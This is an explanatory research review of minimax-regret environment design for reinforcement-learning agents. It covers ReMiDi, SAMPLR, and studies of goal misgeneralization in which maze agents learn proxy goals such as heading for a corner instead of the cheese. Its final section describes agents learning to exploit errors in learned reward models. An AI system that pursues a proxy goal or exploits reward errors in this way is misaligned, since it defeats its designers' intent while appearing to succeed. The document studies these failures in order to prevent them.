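Making the adversary spread its choices more widely would help the agent see some ordinary mazes, but Beukman and colleagues point out that the adversary would still favour levels that teach nothing. Monette and colleagues mention stagnation as one reason to rank levels by learnability instead of regret. Ranking by learnability could make matters worse in the T-mazes, because they have the highest possible learnability when the agent turns at random, just like the level decided by a coin toss.

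### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Minimax regret treats all policies with the same largest regret as equally good. Beukman and colleagues add a way to choose between them. They start from an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game. They fix what the agent does in every history (the sequence of observations and actions so far) that it can reach in the adversary's levels. Then they remove those levels and look for a new equilibrium on the rest, letting the agent change its behaviour only in other histories. They repeat this until no levels are left. The final policy is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

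In the example, the first round makes the random turn in the T-mazes permanent. The second round removes the T-mazes, so the adversary has to choose ordinary mazes and the agent has to learn to solve them.

Each round leaves the agent's regret in the earlier levels unchanged, because its behaviour there can't change. The round also can't raise the largest regret in the remaining levels, because the agent is always allowed to keep its old policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy. The word "Bayesian" refers to a further theorem that, in every history the agent can reach under this policy, it acts as if it held some belief about which level it is in, updated that belief by Bayes' rule, and made the best choice given that belief.

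The result isn't always the policy with the lowest worst-case regret in the later levels, because the behaviour fixed to protect the first guarantee can carry over to them. If an ordinary maze opens with the same view as a T-maze, the agent must turn at random there too, even if the ordinary maze's goal is always on the left.

#### Why simpler rules fail

Beukman and colleagues give two counterexamples showing that a policy cannot always achieve minimax regret in every history, even when only the levels that are still possible are counted. In the first, two levels have different best first moves but look the same until the second step. Once the agent sees the second observation, it knows which level it is in, and only a policy that chose that level's best first move has no regret. No policy can do this for both levels, because the agent cannot tell them apart when it makes that move.

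In the second counterexample, regret is measured only from the current history onwards. An agent in level A or B sees a signal that is correct 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which level it is in. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, so the regret is $2. But an agent that reapplies minimax regret after seeing the signal ignores its reliability. Since both levels are still possible, the agent bets on each with probability one half, and its regret for the whole task is $100. Minimax regret therefore leads to different behaviour depending on whether it is applied before or after the signal. Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret avoids this conflict by changing the agent's behaviour only at histories that never arise in the earlier rounds.

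### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, turns the definition into a training method:

1. Train a policy and an adversary together until they reach an equilibrium, then store both.
2. Start a new policy and a new adversary.
3. Let the new adversary pick a level, and play it with the stored and new policies combined. The stored policy acts as long as the history could have come from an earlier adversary's level. After that, the new policy acts.
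4. Update the new policy and adversary only if the history could not have come from those earlier levels.
5. When the new pair reaches an equilibrium, store it and return to step 2. Stop when the adversaries have covered every level.

The version Beukman and colleagues tested takes several shortcuts. It uses two to four adversaries, each a robust replay store that trains for a fixed number of rounds, whether or not it has reached an equilibrium. A single neural network replaces the separate policies and learns only from the parts of episodes that the program can distinguish from earlier levels. Because the network doesn't train on earlier stores again, it may forget what it learned from them, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

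#### Experiments

The smallest test has six levels with one decision each and three possible observations, each shared by two levels. In one pair, a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is 1. In each of the other two pairs, the stakes are 0.1 in one level and 0.7 in the other, which makes this minimum 0.175. Ordinary regret training reached the minimum in the first pair, but it stopped choosing the other four levels and left avoidable regret in those pairs. ReMiDi reached the minimum in all three pairs.

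The researchers then built the T-maze example, using exact regret as the score and making half of the randomly drawn levels T-mazes. Robust replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on ordinary mazes and solved more of the held-out ones. The difference was smaller when the adversary could blindfold the agent instead. Robust replay trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but its agents still solved many of the test mazes.

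In another game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers. When it can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for any other. When it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing has an expected regret of 19.7 when the correct lever is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible. Replay trained its agents almost only on games where the correct lever was hidden, and they failed even when they could see it. ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever when they could see it, and did no worse than replay's when they couldn't.

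The last test uses four simulated robots. In some levels, the robot has to walk while the program distorts its movements. In others, it has to guess the sign of a hidden number for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The next table shows the average return for undistorted walking over ten training runs.

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
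| Maximin | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | **257** | **321** | **193** | **344** |

Maximin stalls for a similar reason, since a wrong guess costs far more than any failure to walk.

#### Costs and limits

These effects are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to produce them. They say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can do well in all of the levels. They also suggest that imperfect regret estimates reduce the problem, but this depends on the estimator. For example, after one lucky guess in a T-maze, MaxMC has a benchmark of 1 and a correct prediction of 0, so it gives the T-maze its full regret of 1, while an unsolved ordinary maze still gets 0.

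In theory, ReMiDi may need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round needs its own equilibrium. The program must also check whether an earlier level could have produced the current history. In the experiments, it did this by replaying the agent's actions in every level of the earlier stores. With four stores of 256 mazes each, the last round compares each new maze with up to 768 others. Replaying only works when the same actions always have the same effects. For tasks with chance events, Beukman and colleagues suggest including the random seed in the definition of the level, or training a model to estimate how likely a history is under the earlier adversaries.

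### False beliefs about hidden facts

An adversary can mislead the agent even if it keeps using every level. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the work on robust replay, gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are rarely icy. The car can't easily spot ice in advance, so if the adversary keeps choosing icy roads because they are difficult, the car learns to expect ice and drives slowly in fair weather.

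The effect follows from Bayes' rule. After a given history, the probability of a level is proportional to how common the level is, multiplied by how likely it was to produce that history. An agent trained on the adversary's levels learns to act as if each level were as common as the adversary makes it. If the history rules out every level but one, the best action no longer depends on how common the levels are. The distortion therefore matters only for facts that the agent's observations leave uncertain, such as whether there is ice on the road ahead.

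Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designer knows. If nobody knows how common ice is, there are no true odds to distort, and a minimax regret policy is meant to hedge. The objection is strong when the designer does know the odds and the training method discards them.

#### Apples and bananas

Jiang and colleagues first test the problem in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicks open the locked doors between them and then eats either an apple or a banana. In each level only one of the two earns a reward, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always eating the banana is therefore better, earning 3 on average compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

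A minimax regret policy would eat the banana in only 10 out of 13 levels. Its regret is then 2.31 whichever fruit is correct, but its average score falls to 2.79. In practice, robust replay did worse than this because it kept switching between mostly apple levels and mostly banana levels, which kept reversing the agent's best choice. After 200 million steps, its agents had the lowest returns of all. Domain randomization used the correct odds but levelled off at a return of about 1 because its agents struggled to get through the rooms.

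In a simple correction that Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, the adversary chose the rooms, while the program drew the correct fruit at its true frequency. Agents trained this way crossed more rooms and learned to choose the banana. But under naive grounding, the adversary can no longer give the agent extra practice with rare hidden conditions, such as a very icy road.

#### SAMPLR

Their second method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the adversary pick icy roads but changes what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed level:

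1. The program calculates the odds of the hidden facts from their true frequencies and everything that has happened in the episode so far.
2. It copies the current physical state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden facts there according to those odds.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator works out the reward and the next state.
4. The program uses these results to update the policy and estimate regret, in place of those from the level the adversary chose.

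In the driving test, each piece of track is icy with the same probability, which varies from level to level and averages 1 in 16. If the car has crossed i icy pieces and c clear ones, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is

(1 + i) / (16 + i + c).

After ten icy pieces and ten clear ones, this comes to 31%. So the adversary can put the car in situations that would otherwise be rare, but the car learns to expect as much ice ahead as the evidence so far supports.

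Jiang and colleagues prove that, if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, the policy's decisions are on average nearly the best possible given the true odds of the hidden facts. This holds for the situations the policy meets in every level, however rare the level. The guarantee still allows a car to score badly when it meets ice that was unlikely.

The proof requires the true frequencies, which Savage's rule was meant to work without, and a simulator that the program can reset to any state. It also assumes that the adversary keeps choosing every level that can occur in deployment. Beukman and colleagues object that stagnation breaks this assumption, because an adversary stuck on T-mazes never chooses other levels.

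The next table shows average returns on replicas of Formula 1 tracks after 5 million training steps, over ten runs per method. The car's camera doesn't show the ice, and the car can't brake or accelerate on it.

| Share of track with ice | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | **618** | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | **393** |
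| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | **195** |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | **−1** |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | **−111** |

Naive grounding and SAMPLR do equally well at the true frequencies, so the extra practice on ice did not make the car too cautious. SAMPLR's advantage appears on icier tracks and is statistically significant at 40% ice and above. These results relied on exactly calculated odds and a second simulator that copied the first perfectly. A designer without those would have to learn a model of the hidden facts, and the model's errors would affect training.

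Robust replay's low scores have a different cause from those in the story about the cautious car. Its agents met less ice in training than agents trained on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues think this is because a good driver can score higher on a clear track, so a poor one can fall further short there, which gives clear tracks higher regret. The adversary's levels therefore seem to have made the car too optimistic about ice.

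## Whether regret training prevents agents from learning the wrong goal

The agents in the last section did badly because they couldn't see something, such as ice on the road. An agent that sees everything in its level can still go wrong by becoming good at the wrong task. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, nearly all of which have the cheese in the top-left corner. The designer wants the mouse to learn to go to the cheese, but going to the corner earns almost as much reward. If the cheese is somewhere else in a later maze, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will run skilfully to an empty square.

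Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a second reward function that rewards similar behaviour in most training levels and very different behaviour in some new ones. "Goal" here describes only what the agent does, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a neural network has intentions. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such failures "malign", in contrast to "benign" failures, where the agent only becomes incompetent.

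Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret training can prevent goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret in any maze where it could have reached cheese somewhere else. An adversary that looks for high-regret mazes should therefore keep choosing these until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

### Levels that separate two goals

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, in a maze with the cheese in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly.

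A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true score more than C below the best possible. In the experiments, a mouse that reaches the cheese on step d scores 0.999ᵈ⁻¹. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best possible score is about 0.981, while a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there scores 0. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C up to about 0.98.

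Because the definition requires only "at least one" such policy, a level can count as distinguishing even if a corner-seeking mouse might happen to find the cheese. If walls seal off the corner, for example, every policy earns zero proxy reward, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese and one that runs straight to it. When C is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because pursuing the proxy there loses some true reward, but never more than C.

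Goal misgeneralization becomes a danger when the mix of levels changes between training and deployment. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment. Assume all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1, for example when the cheese is almost always in the corner during training and almost never there in deployment.

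### What the two theorems prove

Both theorems assume that the agent can see its level, and the first also assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem concerns the usual objective, the highest average score in training. If α is no larger than the training tolerance ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best average score in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and scores more than βC below the best average there. The proof constructs that policy:

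1. In each distinguishing level, the policy does something that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C. By definition, such behaviour exists. In every other level, it does anything that is optimal for the proxy.
2. In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because its behaviour there is also optimal for the true goal. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no larger than ε.
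3. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

The theorem shows only that at least one near-optimal policy has the wrong goal. Training might produce a cheese-seeking policy instead, depending on tendencies of the network and the training algorithm that the theorem doesn't account for.

The second theorem uses the earlier result that the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero for agents that can see their level. A policy within ε of minimax regret therefore loses at most ε in every level, and so under any mix of those levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. The proof doesn't use the proxy goal at all, so the designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. (If the agent can't see its level, the gap in irreducible regret from the previous section adds to the limit.)

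Suppose distinguishing levels make up 0.5% of training, so α = 0.005, and the tolerance ε is 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, which is within the tolerance. If every deployment level is 0.9-distinguishing, a mouse of the kind in the proof loses more than 0.9 there. A policy within 0.01 of minimax regret loses at most 0.01 in deployment. It could also lose 0.01 in every training level, which would make its average training score lower than the corner-seeking mouse's.

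#### The same tolerance is stricter in the worst case

As shown earlier, requiring a policy to be within ε of optimal is much stricter for the worst case than for the average. If a policy misses the cheese in just one layout out of a billion, its worst-case regret may be more than ε above the minimum.

Average-score training would need a tolerance 200 times stricter than the original to give a similar guarantee. To keep the average loss in the distinguishing levels to 0.01 when they make up 0.5% of training, the policy must be within 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 of the best training average. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average loss over the distinguishing levels, weighted by how often each occurred in training.

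So the contrast between the theorems is partly because the second assumes a much better policy. The case for using regret therefore depends on an adversary making such a policy easier to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this in an appendix. If the agent is within ε of its lowest possible average regret on the adversary's levels, and the adversary is within δ of the highest average regret it could cause, the agent's worst-case regret is at most ε + δ above the minimum. The agent then only has to do well on average, as in ordinary training, but the average is over the adversary's levels.

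The adversary doesn't have to change the mix of levels much. If the corner-seeking mouse loses 0.98 in each distinguishing level, raising their share from 0.5% to 2% gives it an average loss of about 0.02, which is outside the tolerance. But if the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese outside the corner, the mouse may have almost no regret on the adversary's levels while its true worst-case regret is 0.98. Then δ is about 0.98, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the adversary finding the rare levels, which is the hard part.

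### Testing the claim in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well actual adversaries find these levels. They built three environments on 13-by-13 grids, each with randomly placed walls and a 128-step time limit.

In the first maze, the mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. The second also contains a dish, usually under the cheese, and touching either one ends the episode. The agent's observation includes the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish easier to learn about.

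In the third environment, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time. The division between ordinary and distinguishing levels is only approximate here, because how much time a detour takes depends on where the objects are.

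The team varied the share of distinguishing levels among the random training levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They compared domain randomization with robust replay and ACCEL, then tested all agents in distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each adversary used one of two regret estimates. The sampled estimate is similar to MaxMC, but subtracts the current policy's average return instead of a predicted one. For the exact estimate, the benchmark is the best possible return, which a search program calculates. For keys and chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects.

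#### When domain randomization fails

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization scored poorly in distinguishing levels but did well at the proxy goal there. They still did well in ordinary levels. The agents had therefore learned the wrong goal, since a merely incompetent mouse would not have reached the corner.

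An earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggested that a small share of distinguishing levels might be enough. In their version of the video game CoinRun, a 2% share prevented goal misgeneralization, but they didn't test smaller shares. The thresholds of 1% and 10% show that no single percentage is safe for every task.

#### How much regret training helps

In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, all the regret methods still produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the random levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 200 million steps of domain randomization include only about 16 distinguishing levels out of about 1.6 million, if each of the 256 parallel simulations gets a new random level every 128 steps.

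The improvement came from the adversary, which in nearly every setting selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have. Once such a level is in the store, the proxy-seeking agent's regret on it keeps it ranked high, and ACCEL can fill the store with edited copies. Replay, which doesn't edit levels, was less robust overall. As distinguishing levels became rarer among the random ones, the adversaries selected fewer of them too, and all the other regret methods eventually failed.

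Longer training is an alternative, since it also gives the agent more experience of rare levels. The team tried this with the dish. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left it less robust than most regret methods were after 200 million. Regret methods took about twice as long per training step, but domain randomization had over seven times as many steps, so extra computing time doesn't explain the regret methods' advantage.

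The results also depended on how the agent's observations encoded the dish. When the program encoded the dish's position only once, like the cheese's, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies made domain randomization significantly more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret methods. This is good evidence that regret training can counteract a network's preference for an easy feature if some training levels penalize relying on it.

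The agents still fell short of the ideal in the second theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in one fixed maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Better adversaries and more distinguishing levels increased the number of positions where the agents succeeded, but they still failed at some.

#### Why keys and chests went wrong

In the third environment, ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than domain randomization. The agent is unlikely to get a high score by luck in a level with only three chests, so the sampled benchmark for that level stays too low. The adversary therefore doesn't select distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would.

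ACCEL copies and edits levels, which seems to have made the error worse because it can fill the store with variations on the wrong levels. The same method succeeded with exact regret, so its best results depend on a solver that few real tasks have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret training to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare high-regret levels. The failure with keys and chests suggests that regret training will improve in this way only if the regret estimates improve too.

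#### Maximin training

An adversary that looks for low scores would also select a maze where the mouse ignores the cheese, but it can get equally low scores from unsolvable mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the corner and chest environments by changing replay and two versions of ACCEL to keep the levels where the agent scored lowest.

The agents trained with maximin failed in both distinguishing and ordinary levels, so they didn't learn even the wrong goal. The stores quickly filled with levels where the agent scored nothing. In the corner environment, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of random ordinary levels. The researchers think the agents almost never received a reward and so had nothing to learn from.

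### Whether training can reach the distinguishing levels

An adversary can only select levels that the training program can produce. If the cheese is in the corner of every available maze, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse have the same regret in each one, which is zero if both take the shortest route.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this limit by changing what ACCEL's edits could do. Each edited level went through 12 small changes.

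- **No change of class.** This is the version from the main experiments. A copy of a distinguishing level stays distinguishing.
- **Reset at the end.** The last change puts the cheese in a random place with probability α and in the corner otherwise. If α is 0.001, about 999 of every 1,000 copies of a distinguishing maze become ordinary again. This version did worse.
- **Occasional resets.** Each change has a 1 in 12 chance of being such a reset, so about 35% of edited levels contain none. The results fell between those of the first two versions.
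- **Free placement.** The last change always puts the cheese in a random place, whatever α is. This version filled the store with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

In the last result, the random generator produced no distinguishing levels at α = 0, but the editor produced them all the time. A designer who knows that the cheese can move could also add mazes with randomly placed cheese to domain randomization, which learns the right goal when such mazes are common enough. The result shows that the editor can make up for a generator with poor coverage, but not that regret training can discover a kind of variation that the designer left out of both.

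Regret training may sometimes teach the right goal even when the distinguishing training mazes cover only some of the possible cheese positions. In another test, these mazes had the cheese only in a small region near the corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The regret methods selected more of the distinguishing mazes and sometimes learned to find the cheese throughout the maze. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, since it covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

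#### What agents learn when nothing separates the goals

If two goals earn the same reward on every training level, something other than the reward determines which one the agent pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. In a maze that contains only a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward.

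The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve learned to reach one object, and the others learned a second object in a further stage of training. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, a bias earlier researchers had also found in this type of network.

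These results show a limit of regret training. An agent that prefers crosses and an agent that prefers red things have the same regret in a maze with only a red cross, so maximizing regret does not lead the adversary to favor mazes that would correct either agent. The designer would have to include mazes with, for example, a red ring and a blue cross, and a reward that specifies which one is right.

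Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. When both objects were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned less about the new shape. If an adversary finds distinguishing levels only late in training, the agent may therefore already have an established wrong goal. However, the agents trained with a single object in each maze, so keeping an old preference never reduced their reward. The experiment doesn't show that the preference would survive levels that penalize it. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, and they used ordinary reinforcement learning without a regret adversary.

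### Why the simpler goal often comes first

A mouse trained on enough mazes with the cheese in random places eventually learns to go to the cheese, but it may go to the corner first. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed this in a simplified version of the cheese environment, without walls inside the grid. In a typical run, the mouse's policy passed through three stages:

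1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the corner, and takes a route through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

The policy stayed almost the same for long periods and then changed quickly. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes, so many mazes already penalized the corner-seeking policy. A higher share of such mazes, or less discounting of later rewards, sometimes made the mouse skip the second stage.

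The paper's explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks, where many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. It considers an idealized learner that has seen n episodes. Up to smaller terms, this learner prefers the kind of policy with the lowest value of

n × (average regret) + λ × log n,

where λ measures how complex the policy is for the network. Regret here is an average over a fixed distribution of levels, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average score.

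A simple policy can be preferable at first because its lower complexity outweighs its higher regret. If the two policies differ by Δλ in complexity and by ΔG in average regret, the learner switches to the better one when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔG.

Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in 25 runs. The estimates averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages, so complexity rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts.

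Under this formula, selecting distinguishing levels more often could make the learner switch sooner. The complexity difference between the second and third stages is roughly 200. With a difference of 200, the idealized learner switches after about 530,000 episodes if the corner-seeking policy's average regret is 0.005 higher than the cheese-seeking policy's. If an adversary selects enough distinguishing levels to raise the regret difference to 0.5, the learner switches after about 3,200 episodes. These numbers only illustrate the formula. The theory doesn't cover an adversary that keeps changing the levels, and nobody has yet established how closely ordinary neural-network training follows the idealized learner.

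The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes a policy whose worst-case regret is already close to the lowest possible, but Elliott and colleagues argue that training may settle for a long time on a simpler policy with higher worst-case regret, even if the network could represent the right one. If training in the illustrated run had stopped after about 2,000 updates, the mouse would have been left with one of the earlier policies. A designer who stops regret training too early could have the same problem.

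The corner-seeking stage also qualifies the finding about persistent preferences. Most of these mice first went to the corner and later stopped, in training where going there often reduced their reward. An early wrong goal can therefore disappear if enough levels penalize it. Neither 2026 paper tests minimax regret training, so their support for it is indirect. They make it more plausible that agents learn the wrong goal because distinguishing levels are rare, and that more of these levels would help, but they also give reasons why agents might learn the right goal late or never.

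### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

Both theorems assume that the true reward is available in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to get the reward wrong in such unusual cases. For example, a designer who has only seen mazes with cheese in the corner might write a program that rewards the mouse for reaching the corner.

Regret training would make this mistake worse. Under the faulty reward, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any maze, including those with cheese elsewhere. A cheese-seeking mouse has high regret in those mazes, and the adversary would select them until the mouse stopped going to the cheese. The second theorem then guarantees that the mouse will go to the corner under any mix of levels. If the reward is wrong only in rare levels, domain randomization might not change the mouse's original behaviour there,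 because it hardly trains on those levels.

#### Learned rewards

For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so designers train a model to predict it from examples or people's judgments. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines how a learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still permit high regret.

For example, suppose people judge 1,000 episodes in which a mouse runs to the corner, and the cheese is there in 995 of them. A reward model that always gives a reward of 1 for reaching the corner is wrong in five episodes, an error rate of 0.5%. A mouse trained on this model can have zero regret according to the learned reward, but its true regret in a maze with the cheese 20 steps away is about 0.98. The first theorem describes the same failure in a policy, which can have a good average despite a large error in a few levels.

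A guarantee is possible if the learned reward is accurate everywhere. Suppose that, for every policy in every level, the expected return under the learned reward is within η of the true expected return. Then

true regret ≤ learned regret + 2η.

Under the learned reward, the return of the best policy for the true reward may be too low by η and the trained policy's return too high by η, so the comparison between them can be wrong by 2η. With a learned regret of at most 0.01 and η = 0.02, true regret is at most 0.05 in every level. But the error must be within η for every policy in every level, including levels missing from the data, and a low average error on the training examples can't establish that.

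An adversary could also select levels where the reward model is wrong. Suppose the model gives far too much reward for some behaviour in a rare kind of maze. Until the agent learns that behaviour, its regret, calculated from the model's rewards, is high, so the adversary selects such mazes and the agent learns to exploit the error. Regret training would therefore increase the influence of incorrect rewards in rare levels, just as it does for correct ones.

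Even with a correct reward, regret alone wouldn't show whether an agent with the wrong goal does actual damage, for the reason Marklund and colleagues give.

As a precaution, people could check the reward in the levels that the adversary selects most often before the agent trains on them much. Regan and Boutilier similarly focused their questions to users on the rewards that mattered most to the decision. For future work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of treating the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and rewarding behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty. Their experiments don't test either idea, because the program gave the correct reward in every maze.
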